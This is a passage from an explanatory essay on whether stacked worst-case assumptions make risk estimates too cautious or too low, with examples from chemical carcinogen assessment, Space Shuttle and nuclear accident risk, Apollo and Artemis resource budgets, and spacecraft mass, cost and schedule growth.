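Finkel accepts part of the case against stacking and adds an objection he thinks the critics missed, which is that the same worst-case rule can be much more cautious at one site than at another. Suppose assessors must assume that the most exposed person breathes the air at the edge of a waste site, directly downwind. That is nearly right if someone lives there, but less so if the closest house is hundreds of yards away. The first site's risk estimate might have a 1 in 10 chance of being too low and the second's a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a regulator who sees only the two estimates could spend the money on the wrong site. A uniform safety factor would at least preserve the sites' ranking.

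He disagrees that all the inputs are cautious. Assessors commonly assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, which can understate the risk, even though critics and defenders alike called it the most cautious plausible choice. For vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, extrapolating in a straight line from experiments at very high doses gave one-ninth the potency that extrapolating from low-dose experiments did. At high doses the body's enzymes can't convert any more of the chemical into its dangerous form, so the extra dose does little extra harm and the line comes out too shallow.

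Better data on a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, led the EPA to cut its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks roughly fourfold, but also showed that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by about half. The leaks were near the ground, where people breathe, so the two corrections tended to cancel out.

Assessors also left out differences between people, since standard calculations treated everyone as equally susceptible to a carcinogen. A preliminary study by Finkel suggested that 5% of people might be about 25 times more susceptible than the average person, and 1% about 100 times. On those figures, an estimate based on laboratory animals that is right for the typical person would be about 50 times too low for the most susceptible 2.5%. The figures are tentative, but even a much smaller variation would offset much of the margin that stacking creates.

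Some omissions make several inputs wrong at once. An assessor who overlooks a route of exposure, such as inhaling a chemical that evaporates from hot shower water, may underestimate both the dose and the number of people who receive it. The errors are then correlated, so the calculation that treats the factors as independent overstates how safe the total is.

Resources for the Future's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reports that every re-evaluation of a chemical's risk proposed by then, including those for arsenic, dioxin and the solvent methylene chloride, had lowered the estimate, generally by a factor of about ten. This seems to favour the critics, but Finkel, who worked at the same institute, replies that the sample is biased. Regulators had little money to reassess chemicals, so they relied on outside researchers. Much of the new work on particular chemicals came from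 industry, which has a reason to study those whose risk estimates are likely to fall.

He describes how the EPA cut its estimate of methylene chloride's potency by a factor of 8.8 in 1987. The agency relied on a model of how mice and humans absorb and break down the chemical, using a single best value for each of 46 biological quantities. Two government scientists then gave every quantity a plausible range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation 1,000 times. The 50th-highest result, which estimates the 95% bound, was above the EPA's original figure and more than ten times the revised one. When the agency removed a cautious assumption, it also removed the allowance for uncertainty in the 46 inputs.

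Cautious inputs have the practical advantage of making risk estimates less sensitive to small differences in the data. Finkel compares two imagined animal experiments that differ by a single tumour. The best estimates of the risk at a low dose are about one in 1.7 million and one in 10,000, a 174-fold difference, while the upper bounds differ by only 25%. If an agency regulated on best estimates, the result from one mouse could change its decision.

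Finkel cites individual cases in which caution failed, and his opponents cite others in which it was excessive, but none of this establishes whether the typical assessment is too high. Finkel doubts that anyone will ever be able to check such estimates against real human experience. For most of these chemicals, nothing like Cassini's table exists, so both sides have to argue about the method instead of the results.

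### Risks that nobody listed

Stacking worst-case assumptions adds margin only to the items on the list, so no choice of percentile can account for items that were left off. The early Space Shuttle is the clearest example.

Before the January 1986 Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to collectSPACE. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, a later director of shuttle operations, gave the official figure as 1 in 10,000. Formal analyses also varied widely. Among those compared in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), one gave 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, another gave 1 in 35, and a 1985 study gave 1 in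 131.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's end-of-programme risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk of important earlier flights. She calculated a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A version reported by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. Even the most pessimistic earlier analysis underestimated the risk by a factor of about three.

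These retrospective figures may be somewhat too high. If the risks were 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss was only 7%. At a constant 1 in 12, it was 12%. NASA could have been that lucky, but analysts who know which parts failed may also give those failures too much weight. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight is much harder to reconcile with the record, because it makes the chance of any loss in 25 flights about 1 in 4,000. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 makes that chance 22%, so the loss of Challenger alone would not have refuted it.

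Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the risks that analysts could have counted from those they didn't know about or hadn't taken seriously. In Hamlin's results, they replaced the values for two risks, debris strikes during ascent and failure of the solid rocket motors, with those an analyst would have used if neither Challenger nor Columbia had been lost. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times the risk calculated with the replacement values. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times as high.

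So suppose an analyst in 1986 had listed every recognised danger and arrived at 1 in 50, when the real risk was 1 in 10. Doubling each item on the list, which sounds very cautious, would have given 1 in 25. The total would have been twice too high for the dangers on the list and less than half of the real risk. To reach the right answer, the analyst would have had to multiply everything by five, and nothing on the list would have suggested that number. (The early shuttle figures weren't stacks of cautious assumptions, as far as anyone reports, so they show the effect of missing risks and not a failure of stacking itself.)

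Flight experience alone didn't remove the overlooked risks. Hamlin found that risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell appreciably only after an accident exposed them. Changes to the shuttle could also increase risk. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, in order to comply with a workplace safety directive, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

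*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) explains that new vehicles fail much more often in their early flights than risk models predict, because the models typically describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial failure risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets was about ten times the risk from known causes, and that of the American Atlas about three times. The ratio was close to one for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, which had already revealed the causes that would otherwise have been missing from Delta's risk estimate.

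Those ratios are less certain than they look because they come from comparing early and later failure rates, and poor workmanship on the first few vehicles would raise the early rate just as an unknown hazard would. But the Delta case fits the explanation well. It also suggests that an allowance for missing risks should depend on how new the design is, which a fixed percentile on each listed item can't account for.

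The Reactor Safety Study, the first modern full-scale risk assessment of nuclear power, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. Three accidents is a small sample, and if the prediction had been right, there would still have been a 4% chance of seeing three or more. The prediction was also for American reactors, and only one of the accidents happened in the United States.

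The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, a possibility the study had left out of its estimate for a failure of emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues treat only Fukushima as a known type of risk, although they admit that some would disagree. By their count, the kinds of accident the study considered happened about once in 15,000 reactor-years, close to its forecast.

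British nuclear engineers have complained about the opposite error, too much caution. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* says cautious assumptions are necessary when engineers analyse the accidents a plant must withstand, but calls over-conservatism "relatively common". Its symptoms include safety cases that are unexpectedly large and expensive, and long lists of shortfalls at one facility when a similar or more hazardous one has hardly any. Both complaints can be true of the same plant. If engineers double the radiation dose they assume for a listed accident, they may pay for thicker shielding, but that won't help operators tell what is happening inside the reactor.

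## Power, life support and lifetime: planning for the worst conditions

Engineers size a spacecraft's power system for the worst day of the mission, assuming the weakest sunlight on the route, solar panels at the end of their life and all the equipment running. For life support, they may assume that the crew works hard and the cabin leaks as much as its specification permits.

The output of a solar array is

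P = S × A × η × d × cos θ

where S is the strength of the sunlight, A is the area of the panels, η is the fraction of sunlight that new cells turn into electricity, d is the fraction of that output left after ageing, and θ is how far the panels are turned away from the Sun.

Suppose a satellite near Earth needs 1,000 W with everything switched on. Its designers assume sunlight 3% below average, a 10% loss of output from ageing and the failure of one of its four panels. Together these would reduce output to 65% of normal (0.97 × 0.9 × 0.75), so the designers fit a solar array that produces about 1,530 W when new. If the equipment usually draws 750 W, about half the power goes unused on an ordinary day early in the mission, even though none of the assumptions was a mistake.

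These assumptions may rarely all hold at once, but some bad conditions occur together because they have the same cause. Far from the Sun, solar panels produce less power and heaters need more, so designers are right to assume both. Use can also exceed the plan if a valve sticks, a task takes longer than expected, or the designers left out an important condition.

### Surplus power on Artemis I

On Artemis I, Orion's service module generated 20% more power than planned, and power use was about 25% lower than planned. If the planners had matched supply exactly to demand, Orion would have had 1.2 / 0.75, or about 1.6, times the power it needed.

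Some of the caution came from a shortage of computing time. *Analysis of the Artemis I Orion Spacecraft Power System Performance* (Furin, Hernandez and Patel, 2023) reports that the detailed model took about 20 hours to simulate one mission. Planners had more than 17,000 possible trajectories to check, which would have taken nearly 39 years to run one after another. The engineers therefore built a simpler tool that could scan them all in under two hours, and deliberately made it more pessimistic than the detailed model. They then used the detailed model on the parts of the mission that looked worst. Orion also had to survive the loss of a battery or one of its four solar wings.

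After the flight, Furin and colleagues attributed the extra generation mainly to stronger sunlight in November and December. When they entered the sunlight Orion actually received into the model, its predictions were within about 3% of the measurements. This comparison separates the effect of the stronger sunlight from errors in the model.

The season can't explain the whole surplus, though. Sunlight near the Earth is only about 6% stronger in late November than in early July, when it is weakest. Even if the original estimate assumed July sunlight, the season and a 3% model error would account for only about half of a 20% surplus. The "initial expectations" behind that figure probably came from an older or more cautious estimate than the one the engineers checked. The European Space Agency (ESA), which supplied the module, puts the surplus at about 15%, so the figure may depend on which forecast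 is used.

The lower consumption came from the heaters. Philippe Deloo, who managed the module for ESA, told SpaceNews that they ran less often because the spacecraft was losing less heat than expected. He called this "one of the major lessons learned". Unlike the stronger sunlight, the lower heat loss looks like a forecasting error that engineers could correct before the next flight. ESA later concluded that two of the four solar arrays could run everything while Orion was cruising.

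The main fault in the power system was that switches similar to circuit breakers opened without a command 22 times, which had never happened in ground tests. Controllers could close them again, and the effect on the mission was small. The fault was unrelated to the amount of power, so more sunlight wouldn't have prevented it.

### The launcher and the heat shield

Engineers had underestimated the damage that liftoff would do to the mobile launcher. Besides the broken panels and cabinets, NASA found corroded fuel lines, detached welds, and several destroyed elevators and blast shields. Before Artemis II, engineers stiffened some parts, such as the elevator doors, and made others flexible enough to bend with the blast. They protected other parts with walls or covers. The second launch did minimal damage, according to NASA (2026).

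The heat shield is a more complicated case. Its outer material, Avcoat, chars and wears away during re-entry to keep heat out of the capsule. On Artemis I, more of the charred material came loose than computer models and ground tests had predicted, Orion programme manager Howard Hu said in *NASA's Artemis 1 Orion spacecraft aced moon mission despite heat shield issue*. A lot of the original Avcoat remained after landing, so there was enough material overall. The error was in predicting how the material would come off, and a thicker shield might have behaved the same way.

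For Artemis II, NASA shortened the maximum distance Orion could fly between entering the atmosphere and splashing down. This limited the time the heat shield spent in the temperature range where char had come loose on Artemis I. Engineers counted nine spots of char loss after Artemis II, compared with 103 after Artemis I.

This result is good evidence for NASA's explanation, because the engineers changed the trajectory based on that explanation and got the improvement they had predicted. It is weaker evidence about the next shield. For Artemis III, NASA has changed the Avcoat blocks so that they are more consistently permeable, but that mission will stay in low Earth orbit. Its capsule will therefore return more slowly than one coming from the Moon, and won't test the new blocks under the conditions that caused the original problem.

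### How hard astronauts worked on the Moon

Before the first Moon landing, nobody knew how much energy a moonwalk would take. Astronauts weigh less on the Moon, which should make walking easier, but their boots also grip less, which could make it harder. NASA's *Biomedical Results of Apollo* describes predictions of both outcomes. This mattered because an astronaut who works harder breathes more oxygen and gives off more heat, which the backpack uses up water to remove.

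The planners also had a recent underestimate to worry about. Waligora, Hawkins and colleagues (1975), in *Apollo Experience Report*, write that astronauts on the earlier Gemini spacewalks had used more energy than expected and had at times produced more heat than their life-support system could handle.

According to Carson's *Apollo Portable Life Support System Performance Report*, the first Apollo backpacks were designed for four hours at an average of 1,200 British thermal units, or about 300 kilocalories (kcal), per hour. Two astronauts took part in each of the 14 moonwalks, and the 28 measured averages ranged from 197 to 302 kcal per hour. The overall mean was 234 kcal per hour, 22% below the design rate.

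Buzz Aldrin had the highest rate, on Apollo 11, where his job included trying out different ways of moving. He matched the design rate and may have exceeded it, since Waligora and colleagues estimated an error of 10 to 15% in these figures. But his moonwalk lasted only 2.4 hours, so he used about 60% of the total the backpack could support.

Training on Earth was a poor guide to how much energy astronauts would use on the Moon. For activities on the second and third Apollo 15 moonwalks, they used an average of 393 kcal per hour in training, 70% more than the 230 measured on the Moon. Astronauts training in a pressure suit had to carry its full weight, and they also completed tasks faster than on the Moon. NASA found that measurements from earlier missions were the best guide to energy use on later ones.

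As the measurements came in, planners lengthened the moonwalks. The first moonwalk on Apollo 14 lasted 4.8 hours. Edgar Mitchell worked at the overall mean of 234 kcal per hour and still produced about 1,120 of the 1,200 kcal his backpack was rated for. Carson reports that Mitchell finished with enough battery power for another 26 minutes.

His commander, Alan Shepard, used less energy and had almost three hours of oxygen left, but only 43 minutes of battery power. The battery ran a fan and a pump, which drew a steady current however hard he worked. Most of his spare oxygen could not have extended the walk, because the battery would have run down first. Averaging the surpluses of different resources would therefore overstate how long he could have stayed outside.

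From Apollo 15 on, astronauts had larger backpacks rated for 1,800 kcal, enough for seven hours at about 250 kcal per hour. Multiplying the measured rates by the time outside gives about 1,980 and 1,960 kcal for the two astronauts on Apollo 17's first moonwalk. Both totals are about 9 to 10% above the rating, a difference within the measurement error. Once planners had reliable figures, they used the surplus for longer walks, and this one left little or none of it.

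Forecasts for individual moonwalks could also be too low. *Operational Assessment of Apollo Lunar Surface Extravehicular Activity* compares the 11 moonwalks of Apollo 14 to 17 with their plans. Maderer (2018), in *Sticking to the schedule was difficult for Apollo astronauts*, reports that the forecasts underestimated the use of life-support supplies by up to 20%. Only one of the 11 moonwalks finished ahead of schedule. At times the astronauts were an hour late, mostly because walking or driving took longer than planned, and they sometimes skipped tasks to catch up.

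These results don't contradict the low metabolic rates. Planners set the design rate of 300 kcal per hour when they knew very little, and used it to size the backpack. The later forecasts were for particular moonwalks, and planners could base them on measurements. A 20% overrun of such a forecast may still be well within the backpack's capacity. It is also the largest error, and the average was presumably smaller. Skipping tasks hides some of the overrun, because the record doesn't include the supplies those tasks would have needed.

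### Oxygen, water and electricity in the spacecraft

*Apollo Experience Report* (Nelson, 1973) compares the final forecasts for Apollo 7 to 11 with what the crews used. The table below gives the difference as a percentage of the usable supply, and a negative number means the crew used less than forecast. Apollo 7 and 8 did not carry a lunar lander.

| Resource | Apollo 7 | Apollo 8 | Apollo 9 | Apollo 10 | Apollo 11 |
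|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main craft, oxygen | −16 | −9 | −3 | under 1 | −2 |
| Main craft, hydrogen | −6 | −7 | −1.5 | +6 | −2 |
| Lander descent stage, battery energy | none | none | −20 | +1 | −5 |
| Lander ascent stage, battery energy | none | none | −17 | −3 | +2 |
| Lander descent stage, water | none | none | −6 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Lander ascent stage, water | none | none | −21 | under 1 | under 1 |
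| Lander descent stage, oxygen | none | none | −10 | under 1 | −16 |
| Lander ascent stage, oxygen | none | none | −5 | −19 | −20 |

Use was below the forecast in 19 of the 28 comparisons, above it in three, and within 1% in the other six. If the forecasts were equally likely to err in either direction, a 19-to-3 split would be unlikely. The comparisons aren't independent, since overestimating one heater's electricity use also raises the forecast for the oxygen used to generate that electricity. But Nelson traces many of the errors to cautious inputs.

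On Apollo 7, planners assumed that the astronauts and cabin would use 0.53 pounds of oxygen per hour, the figure in the specification, but the actual rate was about 0.36. They also allowed 30 pounds for venting a tank that never vented. On Apollo 9, several of the lander's heaters drew less than 2 amperes on average, compared with a forecast of 4.5. In each case, the planners used a cautious value instead of the expected one, so the gaps came from errors in the forecast and not just from mild conditions.

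With experience, the overestimate of the main craft's oxygen use fell from 16% to 2% over the five missions. But for the lander's ascent stage it grew from 5% to 20%, because the forecasts assumed that the cabin would leak the specified 0.2 pounds of oxygen per hour, but it actually leaked about 0.05. The ascent stage had only 4 pounds of usable oxygen, so even a small error in the leak rate added up to a large share of the supply.

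The main exception was hydrogen on Apollo 10. The crew flushed a faulty fuel cell with hydrogen and then had trouble stopping the flow, which raised consumption to 6% above the forecast. The two overruns in battery energy were tiny. Thruster propellant was less predictable than the resources in the table. The main craft used 16% more than forecast on Apollo 9 and 21% less on Apollo 10.

The table's percentages also depend on when planners made the forecast. By Apollo 11, they had watched crews rehearse and had data from four flights. Comparing use with the earliest design estimates could give a very different result. It does for the main craft's thruster propellant, because the budget more than doubled between the early design and the flight.

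### Design life and actual life

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 with a design life of 90 Martian days. Spirit worked for more than six years and Opportunity for more than fourteen. A design life is a minimum that a machine should reach with high probability, not a forecast of when it will fail. The rovers' long lives therefore don't prove that engineers are far too cautious, although people often cite them as proof.

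Suppose a rover has the same small risk of failing each day and a 95% chance of lasting 90 days. Its average life is then 90 / −ln(0.95), or about 1,750 days, and it has a 60% chance of lasting ten times its design life. About one such rover in 18 would last as long as Opportunity, which survived about 5,100 Martian days.

The result is very different if machines wear out at about the same age. If lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one fifth of the average, a rover with a 95% chance of lasting 90 days has an average life of only 134 days. So a rover with a 95% chance of reaching its design life could have an average life 1.5 times or almost 20 times that long, depending on how rovers fail. We can't tell from one rover's lifetime whether its designers set the 95% figure too low.

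Wind accounted for some of the extra operating time on Mars. Planners expected dust to build up on the solar panels and gradually cut off the power, but gusts repeatedly cleaned them. Dust did build up on InSight, a stationary lander that arrived in 2018, and the mission ended in December 2022 because the lander's panels no longer produced enough power.

A spacecraft that lasts longer has more time to encounter the worst conditions. Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009, couldn't tilt its panels towards the low winter Sun, and stopped communicating in March 2010. Opportunity stopped responding in June 2018, when a huge dust storm blocked most of its sunlight. A shortage of power probably ended both missions, although both rovers had seemed to have ample power for years.

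### Spacecraft that leave no record

Records of resource use come mostly from spacecraft that worked, and these usually met milder conditions than their designers had planned for. Beagle 2, a British lander that reached Mars days before Spirit, had a planned lifetime and a power budget, but it never made contact, so nobody could measure its daily power use.

Apollo 13 shows the same problem in a mission that did send back data. An oxygen tank in the main craft exploded on the way to the Moon, so the crew used the lander as a lifeboat. According to NASA, it kept them alive for about 83 hours, with so little power that the cabin temperature fell to between 10 and 13 °C. The original forecast assumed a landing that never took place, so comparing it with actual use would be a poor test of the planners' accuracy. But excluding Apollo 13 from the record would remove the flight on which the crew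 most needed spare supplies.

Selection can make a lifetime estimate look better than it is. Take ten landers, each with a supposed 95% chance of lasting 90 days. Two fail on arrival and the other eight work for 900 days. Anyone who looks only at the working landers will find that they lasted ten times as long as planned. Counting all ten, the average life is still 720 days, but 20% failed before 90 days, four times the nominal rate. (Ten landers are too few to settle the matter, since two or more early failures would happen about 9% of the time even if the 95% figure were right.)

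Operators also switch off some spacecraft that still work, so nobody knows how long these would have lasted. Statisticians handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each spacecraft only while it is under observation. At each failure, they multiply the estimated chance of survival by the share of spacecraft under observation that did not fail.

Suppose the operators switch off one of the eight working landers on day 500 and another fails on day 600. Six of the seven landers still under observation just before that failure last beyond day 600, so the estimated chance of lasting that long is 0.8 × 6/7, or 69%. Counting the switched-off lander as a failure would give 60%. Ignoring the two that failed on arrival would give 86%, which is the mistake people make when they judge design lives by famous survivors.

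## Mass, cost and schedule: resources that outgrow their allowances

Spacecraft often finish a flight with propellant, power or oxygen to spare. But during design and construction, they usually get heavier, cost more and take longer to build than planners expected, often by more than the planners had allowed for such growth. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that cautious estimates are generally too high.

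### How a mass budget works

A rocket can lift only a limited mass, so engineers track a spacecraft's mass from the start of design. They start with the *basic mass*, which is what all the parts in the current design should weigh. They then add a growth allowance to each part, based on the kind of part and how finished its design is. Basic mass plus these allowances is the *predicted mass*. Managers hold a further margin for the whole spacecraft, which brings the total to the *allowable mass*.

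Designers expect a spacecraft to use up its growth allowance, so the allowance is a forecast, and only the managers' margin covers uncertainty. A spacecraft that exceeds its allowable mass has used up both the allowance and the margin.

The usual standard is *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). The 2015 edition is still the latest, although AIAA (2025) has approved a project to revise it. The percentages below come from a US Air Force version, the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018). To get a green grade at each stage, a satellite must have more than the listed percentage of its current basic mass in reserve.

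| Stage | Growth allowance | Managers' margin | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the contract | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Preliminary design review | 12% | 9% | 21% |
| Critical design review | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Release of the drawings | 3% | 2% | 5% |

Take a small satellite with a basic mass of 200 kg at the start of the contract:

| Part | Basic mass, kg | Allowance rate | Allowance, kg |
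|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, new design | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Wiring, new design | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Equipment that has flown before | 110 | 5% | 5.5 |
| Total | 200 | 16% | 31.5 |

The rates for the new parts come from the standard's 2006 edition, and the 5% is an assumption. The predicted mass is 231.5 kg. If the allowable mass is 265 kg, the managers hold 33.5 kg, or 17% of the basic mass. The two layers total 65 kg, or 32.5%, so the satellite gets a green grade.

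By the critical design review, when engineers have nearly finished the design, the two layers must still exceed 12%. The basic mass can therefore rise 18%, to about 236 kg, before the satellite loses its green grade.

### How much spacecraft actually grow

*An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) covers ten NASA science missions launched between 2000 and 2007. From the start of preliminary design to launch, their mass grew by 43% on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The common guideline was to reserve 30% for growth. If growth follows a bell curve with that average and spread, about three in four missions will exceed the guideline, and covering 95% of missions would take an allowance of about 74%.

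With only ten missions, the average is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but even the low end, 33%, is above the guideline. A review by the Johnson Space Center (1976) found average growth of about 40% in the aerospace vehicles it judged most relevant, compared with 5% for aircraft, whose designers were working with familiar technology.

If the example satellite's mass grew like the average of the ten missions, it would weigh 262 kg at the critical design review and 286 kg at launch, which is 21 kg above its allowable mass.

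The guideline works better later in the project. Average growth had reached 19% by the preliminary design review and 31% by the critical design review. The average satellite therefore still had to gain about 20% of its mass at the first review and 9% of its mass at the second. The AIAA standard sets allowances of 21% and 12% at those reviews, which cover average growth but leave very little for a satellite that grows much more.

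Mass growth also varies too much between parts for a single percentage allowance to suit them all. Instruments grew by 67% on average, and one grew by 155%. Communications equipment grew by only 6%, and some propulsion systems ended up lighter than planned.

Power needs grew by 42% on average, with an even wider spread than mass. This is consistent with the surplus power on Artemis I, because engineers size the final power system for the worst conditions. A system can therefore outgrow its early design and still have plenty of power to spare in flight.

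The largest comparison with the AIAA allowances covers military and spy satellites. *Satellite Mass Growth* (MacKenzie and Burgess, 2016) compared planned and final masses on 21 American contracts since 1980. It excluded 550 of the initial 1,218 pieces of equipment, mostly because the planned and final lists did not match. The table shows the growth of entirely new hardware beside the 2006 allowance for a part that exists only as an estimate, all as percentages of basic mass.

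| Hardware | AIAA allowance | Repeat contracts | Demonstrators | Contracts won in competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics under 5 kg | 30 | 36 | 40 | 69 |
| Electronics, 5–15 kg | 25 | 23 | 26 | 43 |
| Electronics over 15 kg | 20 | 20 | 22 | 36 |
| Structures and mechanisms | 25 | 46 | 51 | 89 |
| Thermal control | 25 | 29 | 51 | 75 |
| Batteries | 25 | 43 | 47 | 82 |
| Solar arrays | 30 | 43 | 47 | 82 |
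| Wiring | 60 | 43 | 47 | 82 |
| Propulsion | 25 | 38 | 43 | 73 |

The comparison overstates how far the allowances fall short, as MacKenzie and Burgess acknowledge, because the actual figures include growth from changed requirements, which the managers' margin should cover. Even with the standard's 15% margin added to every allowance, growth exceeds the total in all nine categories for contracts won in competition, five for demonstrators and two for repeat contracts. The standard therefore looks adequate for repeat contracts, where a company builds something like its last satellite, but much too low for contracts won in competition.

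Reusing old designs saved less mass than planners hoped. Engineers modified most of the boxes they had planned to use unchanged, and most of the modified boxes got heavier. The Air Force version of the standard roughly halves the managers' margin for satellites made mostly of unchanged designs, so the smaller margin depends on those designs staying unchanged.

After these findings, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) recommended that NASA require the AIAA standard when it buys spacecraft. It also recommended a database of past mass growth, so that planners could check the standard's percentages against it.

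### Cost and schedule

All ten missions studied by Freaner and colleagues overran their cost and schedule. Final costs averaged 113% above the baseline without reserves and 76% above the baseline with them (standard deviation 51 points), so the reserves covered less than a fifth of the growth. Development took an average of 16 months, or 36%, longer than planned.

An earlier study of 40 missions found smaller overruns, averaging 27% in cost and 22% in schedule beyond the reserves. Its figures came from NASA budgets instead of project accounts, and it included some cheap, quick missions from the 1990s that grew very little. Even so, only 12.5% of the missions avoided growth (Bitten, 2008).

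That record doesn't show that the planners' worst-case bounds failed, because the budgets were nowhere near worst-case bounds. According to Bitten (2017), NASA had historically budgeted its missions at about the 20% confidence level. At that level about 32 of 40 missions should overrun, and 35 did. (If analysts worked out the 20% from the same kind of overruns, the agreement is less impressive than it looks.)

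The NASA Office of Inspector General traces the remedy to 2009, when NASA formally adopted the joint confidence level, the probability that a project will meet both its cost and schedule targets. Analysts calculate it by running a Monte Carlo simulation of the project's linked tasks, each with a range of possible durations and costs, and finding the share of runs that finish on time and within budget.

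NASA's policy is to budget large projects at the 70% confidence level, unless the official in charge approves a different one. The project manager gets funding at about the 50% level, and headquarters may hold the difference. A manager who runs out must ask for more, so the upper part of the reserve is harder to spend unnoticed.

The latest figures come from *NASA* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers 18 projects in development. In the past year, three reported cost overruns totalling $501 million and two reported delays totalling two months. Measured from the projects' original baselines, overruns totalled nearly $4.7 billion and delays totalled 14 years.

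Orion accounts for about $3.5 billion of those overruns, on a baseline of $6.8 billion. A few completed projects also caused much of the overrun in their group. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that most of the 53 projects completed since 2009 avoided significant cost overruns, but three accounted for almost half of the total. A typical project can therefore stay close to its budget even when the agency's total overrun is large.

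Without the worst project, the James Webb Space Telescope, average cost growth in 2014 was only 3%, according to GAO's *NASA Acquisition Management*. But nobody knows beforehand which project will be the worst, and reserves exist partly to pay for projects like that one. Growth also did not stay that low. SpaceNews reported that the average in GAO's tenth yearly assessment was at least 18.8%, though this was down from more than 45% earlier in the decade.

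GAO's count of completed projects also doesn't show whether 70% of them kept their commitments, because a project can avoid a significant cost overrun and still miss its cost or schedule target. Four projects finished during GAO's latest review, which is a small sample. IMAP, a probe that studies the edge of the Sun's influence, launched three months early and under budget. Orion, the radar satellite NISAR and an experimental supersonic aircraft all missed their original dates by at least two and a half years and went over budget.

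One success in four is a poor result for commitments meant to be met 70% of the time, but calibrated commitments would do this badly or worse about 8% of the time. Yearly figures for projects still in development don't help much, because overruns tend to appear late. In the ten science missions, average cost growth rose from 20% at the critical design review to 76% at launch.

### Why early estimates are too low

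Early designs are missing parts, and Freaner and colleagues argue that missions also become more complex as engineers learn more about them. Their index ranks a mission's features against those of more than 150 satellites, and by this measure nine of the ten missions ended up more complex than they began.

Requirements also expand. The main example is STEREO, a pair of spacecraft that observe eruptions on the Sun. Between a 1997 concept study and launch in 2006, the planned data rate rose from 150 to 720 kilobits per second and the data storage from one gigabit to eight. The mass of each spacecraft without fuel more than tripled, from 134 to 421 kg. The cost rose from an estimated $299 million, including a 20% reserve, to $551 million.

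When analysts applied the same cost-estimating methods to the final design, they got the final cost about right. The original estimate was correct for the original design, but NASA built a different spacecraft, and part of the overrun paid for improvements.

The evidence that costs grow because spacecraft get heavier is weak. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) lists a finding of little or no correlation between mass growth and cost growth in 30 NASA science missions. A heavier bracket may cost less than a light one. In the study of 40 missions, problems outside the project's control contributed to growth in 30% of cases, and most of these were launch delays, which cost money without adding mass.

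Sponsors also tend to favour low estimates, so a team competing for a contract has a reason to promise a light, cheap spacecraft. Seven of the ten missions had won a competition. In MacKenzie and Burgess's data, new hardware grew nearly twice as much, or more, on contracts won in competition as on repeat contracts. Experience may explain part of the difference, because companies with repeat contracts had built similar hardware before.

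Competition can produce low estimates even when every bidder is honest. Suppose five bidders each estimate the cost of a project that will actually cost $100 million, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the five bids will average about $77 million. If the sponsor always picks the lowest bid, projects will typically cost 30% more than the winning bid, even though the bids are right on average.

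### When people spend what they have

Cost analysts say that money allocated is money spent. A manager who finishes a task under budget may spend the surplus on more tests, product improvements or keeping the staff on, partly because returning it could lead to a smaller budget next time. That leaves no surplus to cover shortages on other tasks, whose managers ask for more money.

Weight can behave the same way. The *Hypothesis on Weight Growth During the Development Stage of Aircraft* proposes that an aircraft can end up heavier than estimated even if the estimated total was right, because errors in the estimates for individual parts do not cancel out. Suppose designers allot 10 kg to each of two parts, but one needs 8 kg and the other 12 kg. The total of 20 kg is correct, but if the first part's designer uses the full 10 kg because nobody asks for a lighter one, the aircraft ends up 2 kg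 too heavy.

This changes how margins add up across tasks. For example, ten independent tasks might each need $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. If managers return whatever they don't need, the total averages $1 million, and its 95% bound is about $1.1 million.

| What each manager receives and does | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| $100,000, and returns any surplus | $1,000,000 |
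| $100,000, and spends at least that much | $1,080,000 |
| The task's own 95% bound ($133,000), and spends at least that much | $1,333,000 |

In each row a central reserve covers the shortages. For Cassini's burns, adding the separate 95% bounds gave a total far above actual use, because the spacecraft kept any propellant it did not burn. If managers instead spend everything they receive, actual use rises to match the sum of the bounds, and the estimate looks accurate when an auditor compares the plan with the spending.

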